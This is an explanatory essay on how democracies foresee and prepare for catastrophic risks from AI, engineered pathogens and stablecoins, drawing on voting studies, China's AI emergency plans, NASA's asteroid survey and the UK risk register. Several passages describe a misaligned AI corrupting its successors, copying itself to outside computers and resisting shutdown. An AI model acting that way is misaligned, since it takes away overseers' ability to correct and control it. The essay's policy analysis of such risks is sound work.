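# Democracies and catastrophic technology risk: foresight, responses to warnings, and the case for public infrastructure

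## What is claimed about democracies and dangerous technologies?

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of systems that a whole society depends on. Existential risk is the most extreme kind, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Until the twentieth century, such risks came almost entirely from nature. States then built nuclear weapons, and researchers and companies have since developed artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design of organisms with new properties. Some people who work on these technologies fear they could do comparable damage. Elected governments pay for part of this work, regulate part of it, and answer to voters when it goes wrong. People disagree about how well these governments prepare for the worst outcomes.

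*Plurality*, a 2024 book by E. Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, relays a serious criticism of how democracies handle dangerous technologies. Weyl is a political economist and technologist, and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. They wrote the book in the open with a wider community of contributors. It is mainly about how digital tools can strengthen democracy, and it discusses catastrophic risk in only a few sentences of one chapter, as part of a larger argument about public investment.

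### The argument of "A Widening Gulf"

The chapter *A Widening Gulf* argues that technology and democracy have harmed each other. It says that social media, surveillance and speculative finance have weakened democratic societies, and that democratic governments have responded to technology with hostility and neglect. It contrasts this with an earlier period when the public sector in democracies drove the development of information technology, citing the first computers, the internet, satellite positioning and Minitel, France's national network of home terminals.

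They then charge democracies with four failures. Voters and politicians have turned against technology companies, a shift known as the "techlash". Governments have cut their direct investment in information technology, and public research spending has fallen as a share of national income in most rich democracies. Governments have also been slow to adopt technology in public services. On a United Nations index of digital government for 2022, the United Arab Emirates ranked 13th and Saudi Arabia 31st, ahead of Canada, Italy and Brazil. Finally, they have neglected the areas where most technologists want public rules and support, in favor of "more familiar social and political problems".

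Some of this evidence is weaker than the argument requires. Canada ranked 32nd on that index, directly behind Saudi Arabia, and the authors concede that the figures on internet access are mixed. Their most pointed example about funding comes from an interview with Sam Altman. He and Elon Musk, both founders of OpenAI, reportedly asked governments for money and turned to private backers only after repeated refusals.

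But the chapter also traces today's concentration on AI and cryptography to earlier choices by public research funders, who moved money towards those fields and away from the line of work that had produced personal computers and the internet. Private investors followed after a long lag. On this account, governments helped choose the technologies that now worry people, which is a different failing from abandoning them.

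### The passage on catastrophic risk

The passage reports "a growing consensus among technologists" that a number of new technologies may bring catastrophic or existential risks that will be "hard to prevent after they start to emerge". Its examples are AI that could quickly make itself more capable, cryptocurrencies that might endanger the financial system as a whole, and biological weapons that spread easily from person to person. It says technologists often complain that elected governments do not "even contemplate much less plan to confront" these dangers.

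The authors are therefore relaying the technologists' complaint. They cite no survey, statement or named person as evidence of the consensus. The nearest footnote, on the broader charge that governments neglect what technologists care about, deals with open-source software in Europe. Elsewhere in the chapter, a footnote to a related remark about AI and bioweapons cites an essay on design ethics by Tristan Harris, an online video and Daniel Schmachtenberger's website. These would be weak evidence of what technologists in general believe. The authors acknowledge that they set out each side's grievances generously, including some that are "imperfectly supported by the available evidence".

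Better evidence has since appeared that prominent technologists hold this view about AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude that "we are not sufficiently prepared" for AI that rapidly improves itself. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. However, the paper does not single out democracies and has no bearing on cryptocurrency. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, made a similar complaint about other hazards in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, saying that pandemics and climate change had caught the US government "flat-footed". It was arguing for a bill at the time, so it had reason to put the case strongly.

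The words "even contemplate" are too strong for at least one country. Pielke (2024) recounts in *Global Existential Risks* that the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022 with support from both parties. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of catastrophic and existential risks. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out for the research institute RAND. Their *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The US government has therefore contemplated these risks, although an assessment is not a plan.

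### Four claims that need different evidence

The complaint about catastrophic risk and the argument about investment contain, between them, four claims that can be true or false independently of the book's overall thesis:

1. Governments do not foresee these risks.
2. Governments foresee the risks but do not act on them.
3. Democratic governments have stopped funding the technologies.
4. Public funding would make the outcome safer.

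The claims that democracies fail to see dangers and that they fail to act on dangers they have seen cannot both be true of the same government, risk and date, because the second assumes that somebody in government saw the danger. Official assessments and risk registers (a government's lists of threats, ranked by likelihood and impact) are evidence of whether it saw the danger, while laws, budgets and working agencies are evidence of whether it acted. The claim about funding can be checked against financial accounts, and somebody who thinks governments are well prepared could still accept it.

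The claim that public funding brings safety is the hardest to test, since it concerns what would have happened under a different policy. History does not clearly support it. The atomic bomb was a public project from the start. *Planet in Peril* (Bess, 2022) describes how its physicists calculated in 1942 whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it could not. They examined that danger carefully, but the programme still created the danger of nuclear weapons.

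Stablecoins show how a government can pass the test of foresight but fail the test of action. A stablecoin is a crypto-asset whose issuer aims to keep its value steady, usually against the dollar, and typically holds reserves for that purpose. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, has led work on the risks of crypto-assets since 2018 at the request of the G20 group of large economies. According to its *Crypto-assets and Global Stablecoins*, the FSB completed a global regulatory framework in July 2023, and its 2025 review found progress but also significant gaps and inconsistencies between jurisdictions. Any government that supported this work from the beginning but still lacks complete rules has so far failed to act on a risk it foresaw. Slow follow-through is not limited to crypto-assets. The FSB (2026) announced in March 2026 that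 it would look for the causes of a slowdown in carrying out G20 financial reforms generally.

### How each technology might cause a catastrophe

The AI scenario goes back to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote that a machine superior to any person in every intellectual activity could also design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from this passage. In the current version, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next AI systems. Each generation enlarges and speeds up the automated workforce, which builds a better generation, until years of progress take months. Chan and colleagues describe how this could end in disaster. Dangerous capabilities might arrive faster than defences against them. People would do less of the research and might lose the opportunity and skill to notice faults.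 A system with aims its makers did not intend could then corrupt its successors, or spread to computers beyond its operators' control and act against human interests. The worst outcomes they list are humanity's marginalisation and extinction.

The biological scenario does not need such an advance in technology. Somebody deliberately releases an engineered pathogen, or a laboratory loses control of one, and it passes from person to person. Bess stresses that organisms copy themselves, so a small release can have very large effects. The influenza of 1918–20 killed about 50 million people, and only the number of hosts it could reach limited its spread. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large industrial plants, but Bess expects the tools of synthetic biology to spread to many laboratories and individuals. Defence is also slower than attack. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus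 spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to recipients one at a time. That delay would remain even if AI sped up the design of both viruses and vaccines.

In the financial scenario, holders of a widely used stablecoin begin to doubt that its issuer can pay them back, and they rush to redeem. The issuer must sell its reserve assets quickly to pay them. If the sales are large enough, they push down prices, and other institutions that hold the same assets take losses and may cut their lending. Systemic financial risk is the chance that losses in one part of finance spread in this way until credit or payments fail more widely. According to the FSB, crypto markets could transmit stress to the wider economy if they grow substantially, deepen their links with traditional finance, or develop weaknesses that amplify shocks. In November 2025, its governing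 plenary listed the risk of runs among the vulnerabilities of stablecoins, along with the difficulty of regulating issuers that operate in several jurisdictions (FSB, 2025).

### Why a financial crisis and an extinction are different orders of harm

*Plurality* describes all three scenarios as "catastrophic or even existential". This fits poorly with its description, earlier in the chapter, of the harm from crypto speculation as "more contained" than that from the housing finance behind the 2008 crisis. A financial crisis can wipe out savings and jobs, and people may die of the poverty that follows. But it leaves the population, the farms, the factories and the knowledge of how to run them in place. Central banks can lend, governments can guarantee deposits, and legislators can write better rules for the next time. Extinction would leave nobody to do any of this. Counting only people now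 alive, it would kill roughly 160 times as many people as the 1918 influenza, and no financial crisis has a comparable toll.

Scholars and legislators who rank such harms place finance elsewhere or leave it out. Bess distinguishes five levels of harm: the destruction of a city and its surroundings, of large parts of a continent, of tolerable human life everywhere, of all human life, and of all life. He thinks AI and synthetic biology could cause human extinction. Finance is not among his four planetary dangers or the six hazards in RAND's assessment. A collapse of payments so wide that people could not buy food or medicine would count as catastrophic, because a whole society depends on payments, but nothing in the FSB's account of stablecoins would count as existential.

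Definitions of the upper levels vary. The American act of 2022, as published by govinfo, limits existential risk to outcomes that would cause human extinction. As quoted by Pielke, it defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, finds no single crisp definition of global catastrophic risk and notes that only some global catastrophes would end in extinction. The choice of definition matters most for AI. If people survived but permanently lost control of their future to machines, the act would not class the result as existential, but a broader definition would. *Democratising Risk* objects to an approach so broad that it counts any failure to reach a technologically maximal future as an existential catastrophe, because this builds one contested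 idea of a good future into the measurement of risk.

The scenarios also rest on different kinds of evidence. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, so the uncertainty is about who could make a worse pathogen and whether they would. Bank runs are equally familiar, but exposure to crypto-assets is still small. The FSB's annual report, as quoted in crypto.news' *FSB says dollar stablecoins strain emerging economies*, found that crypto-assets "are not widely used in financial services supporting the real economy".

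The case for an intelligence explosion depends much more on models. Chan and colleagues focus on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all AI research, progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. The central estimates they cite, from historical data on three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held progress back, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, because shortages of computing power, long training runs or tasks that resist automation could all slow progress. Ord adds that, mathematically, capability cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, however large the gain per round. He still thinks self-improvement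 might be extremely dangerous, since it could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond.

### Foresight and two kinds of public infrastructure

Foresight is organised work to identify possible future events and prepare for them. Its products include forecasts, as well as the emergency plans and war games that Chan and colleagues recommend. Such plans and exercises can be useful even when nobody can reliably estimate the event's probability.

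Public infrastructure means shared facilities or services that the state pays for or runs. Capability infrastructure helps people develop or use a technology. One example is ARPANET, the computer network that a US Defense Department research agency funded in the 1960s and that grew into the internet. *Policy*, the chapter of the book *Plurality* on what governments should do, takes that agency as a model and proposes spending about 1% of GDP on digital research and infrastructure. Protective infrastructure detects, prevents or limits harm. Examples include vaccine stockpiles and networks of laboratories that monitor for new pathogens.

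The same public research computer can serve as capability infrastructure when a university uses it to train a more powerful AI model, and as protective infrastructure when a safety team uses it to test whether a model will deceive its operators. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments support safety research through grants of computing time, among other means. How much the computer protects people depends on who gets time on it and for what work, which cannot be determined from the size of its budget.

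## Why might an elected government underprepare for a rare disaster?

A government can spend money on preparedness before a disaster, to reduce the harm, or on relief afterwards, to compensate people and rebuild. Political scientists have studied this choice mainly for floods, storms and earthquakes, because these happen often enough to produce statistics. Their work is the best evidence on whether elections push governments towards relief, but it is only indirect evidence about dangers that no voter has seen.

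### What American voters have rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on relief and preparedness in the three years before each election. Relief was mostly direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training, and contingency plans for earthquakes and hurricanes.

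Counties differ in ways that affect both disasters and votes. The study therefore used county fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything constant about a county, such as its position on a coast. Year fixed effects remove the influence of anything that affects the whole country at one election, such as a recession. With both in place, the study compared changes in spending with changes in the vote within the same county. It also controlled for disaster damage and the governing party's previous vote share.

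Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect, with an estimate slightly below zero. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election, and most of that 5 cents went to firefighting grants connected with terrorism.

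The study is observational, and counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, by about 1.8% for each extra percentage point of the earlier vote. Controlling for that vote only partly corrects for this, because some money may still have gone to places where the party was gaining ground anyway.

To estimate the value of what voters were ignoring, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each four-year election cycle with preparedness spending in the previous two. A 1% increase in preparedness spending was associated with about 0.105% less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction was worth about $49 million, while 1% of preparedness spending over two cycles was only $6.7 million. That is $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar in a single cycle. Levees and training keep their value for some time, so they also counted savings in later cycles, after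 allowing 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, which raised the total to about $15 per dollar. This is an average for the projects the government chose to fund. They accept that the next dollar would probably achieve less, since officials tend to fund the most urgent work first.

### Five explanations for the missing reward

Healy and Malhotra offer five reasons why voters might reward relief but ignore preparedness. One is that people prefer private benefits, such as a relief cheque, to shared ones, such as a levee that protects a whole town. The data partly support this, since direct relief payments won votes but shared relief, such as clearing debris, did not. However, only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness in that form.

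Voters may also fail to notice preparedness, especially if journalists cover rescues more than drainage works. The study found that even the largest projects, which should be easier to see, did not win votes. It had no data on media coverage, so it could not test the role of the news.

Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that voters credit the wrong government because a levee may prove useful years after the president who paid for it has left office. Voters may also undervalue prevention because nobody sees the flood that a levee prevented, whereas a family knows exactly what a relief payment is worth. This explanation seems particularly plausible for rare events, but the study reports no test of it.

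The last explanation is shortsightedness. The savings behind the $7 figure come in the cycle after the spending, when another president may be in office, so the figure doesn't show that preparedness pays off quickly enough to satisfy an impatient voter. Better evidence comes from comparing spending in the year before an election with spending over three years. Voters with short memories should reward recent spending more, but they did not. Shortsightedness alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although this test concerns when the money was spent and does not measure how much people value future safety.

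A vivid disaster can change priorities for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, much of it for levees that experts had already called dangerous. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. Part of the fall is due to asking for one choice instead of two, but the fall is too large for the wording to explain all of it.

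### What voters say they want

Election results don't show what people would choose if they knew more, so for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent. They used quotas and weights to make the samples resemble the country, but did not select people at random.

In 2021, 69% of respondents wanted the government to prioritise disaster prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities favoured prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. When asked what came to mind about disaster spending, before either option was mentioned, about 30% of respondents brought up prevention and 33% relief, so the idea of prevention did not come only from the questionnaire. Counterarguments reduced support for both kinds of spending by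 similar, modest amounts.

Respondents then learned about a governor seeking re-election who had either increased disaster spending or left it unchanged. They were told that the increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Even so, spending more on prevention brought the governor 3.3 times as much additional support as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely vote for" the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points when the increase went to prevention and by 1.5 points when it went to relief.

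Survey respondents don't have to pay for what they support, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Eleven were referendums that legislatures put to voters at general elections, and 82% of those passed, compared with 75% of such referendums generally. With only 11 referendums, that difference is about one result. Some votes also followed a recent disaster, when supporters could expect to do well. The results show that voters will sometimes pay for preparedness, but not that it is unusually popular.

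In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to split $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and found more divided opinion. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino emphasise that this is slightly less than half, while Gilens and colleagues see it as evidence of mass support. Compared with actual policy, the more favourable reading is right, since federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, according to Bechtel and Mannino. But an even split is also an easy answer for someone who has never thought about the question.

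The wording may explain part of the gap between the surveys. Gilens and colleagues defined prevention as spending "to prevent a future disaster", which sounds better than preparing for one. When Bechtel and Mannino told people that preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, the average allocation to preparedness rose by about $5 million from a base of $44 million. Living through a disaster made no consistent difference to support for preparedness, whether experience was measured by people's own reports or by damage records for their counties. More patient people favoured preparedness somewhat more.

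### Can both findings be true?

Americans may favour preparedness and still give presidents no extra votes for funding it. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what the governor had done, but real voters often do not know. They suggest that politicians contribute to this ignorance, citing work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise a new levee, and voters who never hear of the levee cannot reward the legislator for it. Politicians may also hear more from people who have just lost their homes than from the larger group that supports protection.

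These two accounts of what voters want cannot both be right. Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters "seem interested only in the cure", whereas Gilens and colleagues blame institutions. Better publicity should change little if voters are indifferent, as the first account implies, but it should win votes if they are uninformed, as the second implies.

In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under Project Impact, which brought local leaders and businesses into disaster planning. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. They call this result only suggestive because the counties may have differed in other ways.

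The surveys make it hard to believe that voters are simply indifferent to preparedness. But they do not show how much the issue would matter in a real campaign, where it competes with wages, taxes and party loyalty. Preparedness plausibly has broad support that rarely decides anyone's vote.

### A 1% risk and a four-year term

The rarer a disaster is, the harder it is for an elected government to justify the expense of preparing for it. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance that it will not happen during a four-year term is 0.99^4, or about 96%. About 96% of governments that prepare will therefore face the next election having spent money on a disaster that has not happened, and governments that do nothing will look prudent just as often. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the figure rises to 99.6%.

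Preparation can still be worthwhile. If the disaster would cost $500 billion, and a $4 billion programme would halve the loss, the programme saves almost $10 billion on average over the term. But voters may judge a successful programme a failure, because in the 4% of terms when the disaster strikes, they see $250 billion of destruction and not the $250 billion that the programme prevented. They also get little chance to learn from experience, since somebody who votes for sixty years has about a 55% chance of never living through such a disaster.

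Healy and Malhotra studied events much more familiar than an engineered pathogen or an AI system outside human control. In 95% of their observations, at least one event had caused $50,000 or more of damage in the county during the three years before the election. If preparedness earns no votes under those conditions, it is probably even less likely to earn them when the danger is unfamiliar. This is an inference, and a survey by Gilens and colleagues gives reason to question it. Their respondents in 2023 supported spending on public health disasters about as much as spending on natural ones.

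Some protection also benefits other countries, which gives each country a reason to let others pay. A $1 billion programme that saved twenty equally exposed countries $10 billion in total would save each one $500 million, so none would gain by paying for it alone. If every government waits for another to pay, nobody builds the programme. This problem, which economists call free-riding, does not require shortsighted voters and would also arise among dictatorships.

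The problem is smaller when one country receives a large share of the benefit. A country that received a quarter of it would get $2.5 billion back and could sensibly pay for the protection alone. The size of the problem also depends on the kind of protection, since a vaccine stockpile mainly serves the country that owns it, while containing an outbreak at its source helps everybody.

### Do autocracies prepare better?

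Most of the evidence suggests that democracies do better than autocracies in disasters, even though a ruler who faces no real election can, in principle, plan for longer than four years. This suggests that elections are not the main obstacle to preparing. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2003), Kahn examined 48 nations from 1980 to 1999 and found fewer deaths in democracies and in countries with better institutions. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* similarly reports that democracy, institutional quality and peace all lowered the predicted human cost of floods from 2000 to 2018, and that the breakdown of peace raised predicted deaths especially sharply.

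In Amartya Sen's account of famine, democratic governments are under pressure to act because newspapers can expose a failure, opponents can campaign on it, and voters can remove the government responsible. But this pressure alone does not produce shelters or sound buildings. *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016) combined global data on disasters, democracy and the quality of public administration, and found that greater democracy was associated with fewer people affected only where institutions worked well. Where they worked badly, disasters seemed to affect more people in democracies than in authoritarian states. This does not directly contradict Kahn's result, which was about deaths rather than the number of people affected.

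None of these comparisons isolates the effect of elections, because democracies also tend to be richer and better administered, and statistical controls can only partly adjust for these advantages. Governments that censor the press may undercount the dead, which would make autocracies look safer than they are. All these studies concern recurring disasters, so a regime that handles floods badly might still plan well for an unprecedented one.

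China's planning for AI emergencies shows what an autocracy can do about an unprecedented danger. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes several steps. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should establish early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued a response guide for generative AI services. The guide has four levels of severity and covers preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

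Beyond these documents, China has done less to prepare, and Zhang and colleagues call its mechanisms for preparedness "underdeveloped". Existing rules require safety assessments before release, but mainly target forbidden content and ordinary security problems. The documents that address catastrophic risk are largely non-binding. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risks and, as California already does, company plans for dangerous capabilities. They also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

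Chinese regulators can move quickly once a problem is visible. In early 2026, after the AI agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments, they restricted its use in state enterprises and government agencies. But they were reacting to a product already in use, not preparing for a catastrophe.

The Soviet Union could sustain a project for many years without facing voters, but it used that freedom to develop biological weapons and to hide an accident from which others could have learned. It joined the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, then secretly expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government kept to that account for over a decade. The United States, a democracy, also ran a biological weapons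 programme until President Nixon renounced it in 1969.

Elections may therefore weaken a government's incentive to prepare, but a government that doesn't face them is under less pressure to admit mistakes. Capable administration seems to matter for both elected and unelected governments.

### The American search for asteroids

The United States has prepared for one rare danger with some success. In 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to identify by 2020 at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across (Office of Senator Kelly, *NEO Surveyor*, 2026). An object of that size could devastate a region.

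Astronomers searched for the largest asteroids first. Dagle writes in *NASA's Planetary Defense Telescope (NEOSM) is Too Important to Cut* that by 2010 they had located nearly all the potentially hazardous asteroids more than a kilometre across, about 1,000 in total. Dagle, who campaigns for the survey, calls the impact of such an object a likely extinction event. That is probably too strong, since the object associated with the end of the dinosaurs was about ten times as wide. Still, finding these asteroids has greatly reduced the uncertainty about the worst impacts.

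The search for smaller objects went less well. Congress gave NASA the task but specified no money for it (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). The NASA Office of Inspector General found that one full-time employee was overseeing the programme in 2014. The budget grew more than fortyfold in ten years, from a very low base, but NASA missed the deadline. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch*, astronomers had found only 44% of the objects estimated to exist after twenty years of searching.

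Many of the undiscovered asteroids are too dark to spot easily from the ground, so NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for their heat. Citing an inspector general's review, The Washington Times (2026) reports that funding constraints had delayed the expected launch from 2026 to 2028, and that the estimated cost had risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. SpacePolicyOnline described the project as on track for 2027.

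Asteroids were easier to prepare for than AI or engineered pathogens for several reasons. Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist and count the ones they have found, so NASA can report progress even in a year when nothing hits the Earth. Nobody can make a similar count of the ways an AI system might escape control. Asteroids also follow predictable orbits and do not adapt to defences, as a human attacker might. No large industry profits from leaving them undiscovered. The survey costs little for a country as rich as the United States, which would gain enough from it to justify paying without waiting for other countries.

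The public has also seen a small version of the disaster. In February 2013 an object 18 metres across exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. It destroyed buildings and injured more than 1,000 people, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

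## How well have governments seen catastrophic risks coming?

Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found, but governments have to rely on judgement for most other dangers, and many record those judgements in a risk register. The British register is the most useful to examine because Covid-19 tested it severely and the public can read much of it. The government first published it in 2008, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. During the pandemic, the official in charge still told a parliamentary committee that other governments regarded the assessment behind it as a "gold standard", as a member recalled in the House of Lords (2023).

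### From a scenario to a plan

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how officials produce the assessment. Each department identifies dangers in its own field and writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one, meaning the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work, arranges for others to challenge the scenario. The department then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact from one to five, and the Cabinet Office chooses one department to lead preparations for the danger. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, departments and local emergency planners use the results to write response plans and build the capacity to carry them out.

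The UK's latest National Risk Register, published in July 2026, contains 95 risks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a pandemic within five years at 5–25%, or roughly 1–6% a year if the chance is the same every year. This scores four for likelihood. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the impact scores five, or "catastrophic". The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic losses and damage to essential services.

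The choice of scenario matters more than the score, because planners take their assumptions from the scenario. Hilton told the Lords committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that officials had chosen the influenza scenario partly for what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". Such a scenario reflects what the health service could handle as well as what a virus might do, but readers of the register could easily take it as a forecast.

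### What the British method leaves out

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that the NSRA excludes the most important dangers by design, leaving out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Hilton, who with a colleague had interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants, reported both limits in his evidence on the 2019 assessment. He said officials had shortened the time horizon from five years to two in that edition and removed much of the longer-term thinking.

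The 2026 guide extends the two-year limit to five years for accidents and natural hazards but keeps it for deliberate attacks, on the grounds that attackers' methods change faster. The two-year limit therefore still applies to the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen. It suits that risk poorly, because vaccines, laboratories and trained staff can take longer than two years to put in place.

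The likelihood limit of 1 in 100,000 a year is harder to confirm. The lowest band in the 2026 guide covers anything below 0.2% and has no stated minimum, although officials may still apply one in the classified assessment. The limit is very low in any case, since even a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century works out at about 1 in 100,000 a year. Hilton's more serious objection is that officials need a reasonably accurate estimate before they can apply any limit, and they don't have one for an unfamiliar technology.

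The impact scale also hides differences between very large disasters. In the 2019 version, according to Hilton, any event that killed more than 1,000 people scored five. The upper limit of each band was five times that of the band below. If the scale had continued this way, an event with 211,000 deaths would have scored eight, and the death of everybody in Britain would have scored eleven. The 2026 scale still stops at five, so a minister who sees only the scores cannot distinguish a very large disaster from one that destroys the country.

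Officials have often added risks only after a version of them has happened. Volcanic ash entered the national assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although Hilton points out that records from the 1700s had already suggested such an event was likely. The 2026 register has a new entry on digital failure that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Adding risks after they occur is a sensible way to learn about events that recur, but it doesn't help with a danger that would leave no opportunity to update the register.

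### Why AI is not an emergency in the register

The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, which does its damage over years, rather than an acute risk, which is a sudden event that needs an emergency response. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), its first assessment of medium- and long-term risks, covers 26 of them. Asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 guide keeps that classification, and its list of the most significant risks has no separate entry for AI.

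A reasonable argument for this is that AI may do much of its harm by making other dangers worse. The guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. Officials responsible for an acute risk must now also show how chronic risks affect it, so adding a separate AI entry could mean counting the same attack twice.

But this argument does not cover an AI system that copies itself to outside computers and resists being shut down. That would be a sudden event requiring an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Without a scenario, no department has to work out who would detect the system, who would be in charge, or what legal powers they would need. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's only current way to prepare for such an emergency is a separate assessment of what the state can do in any crisis. So the government has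 recognised that AI is dangerous, but its main emergency planning does not yet include the kind of AI disaster that technologists fear most.

### The pandemic that Britain expected

Covid-19 is the best test of the register because officials had taken pandemics seriously. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020. The 2017 edition gave influenza and "emerging infectious diseases" the same likelihood score, four out of five, but very different impacts. An influenza pandemic could make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. An emerging disease, such as a new coronavirus, might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100.

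By January 2023, the Covid-19 death toll reported in the House of Lords was about 211,000. This was more than 2,000 times officials' upper estimate for an emerging disease, but well within their range for influenza. Officials had therefore foreseen a disaster of this size, but expected influenza to cause it.

The type of virus mattered because Britain had planned for influenza. Hilton found that the government's influenza strategy said little about how to slow the spread, beyond isolating the sick and possibly closing schools, and did not discuss lockdowns. The preparations also did not allow for people spreading the virus without symptoms, which makes it much less useful to isolate only those who feel ill. Finding people without symptoms requires wide testing, but Britain had too little capacity and stopped testing in the community in March 2020.

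The civil servants Hilton spoke to thought the 2017 estimates were justifiable on the evidence of the time. Hilton disagreed, citing academic papers and surveys already available that showed pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. The government's own exercises support him. In February 2016, the year before the estimate of up to 100 deaths appeared, health officials ran Exercise Alice, which simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. They identified problems with quarantine, protective equipment and community sampling, all of which recurred in 2020.

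The government also learned from Exercise Cygnus, a large simulation of an influenza pandemic in 2016, that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe one. Karen Reddin, who took part, told the Lords committee that ministers and officials lacked the will to apply the lessons while they were occupied with the Brexit referendum and its aftermath. The government's 2018 biological security strategy devoted one of its 48 pages to implementation. Another witness said that officials had carried out very little of the strategy by the time Covid-19 emerged.

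### The inquiry and what changed

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory investigation chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and inadequately even for that one. It criticised the reliance on a single influenza scenario and a pandemic strategy from 2011, and found that planners had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease and thought too little about stopping its spread. Its ten recommendations included using a wider range of scenarios and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

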